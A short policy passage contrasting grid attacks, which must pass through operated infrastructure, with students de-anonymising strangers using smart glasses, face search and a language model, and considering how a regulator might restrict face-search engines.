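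An attack on the grid has to pass through chargers and wires that somebody operates, which gives the grid an advantage over many other targets. The students who identified strangers with smart glasses, a face-search engine and a language model needed no such network. Nothing records how often people lose their anonymity in the street, and no operator can pause the combination while it investigates. A regulator could still decide to protect anonymity and hire testers to find out which public tools defeat it. It would then have to restrict a component the combination needs, most obviously the face-search engine.
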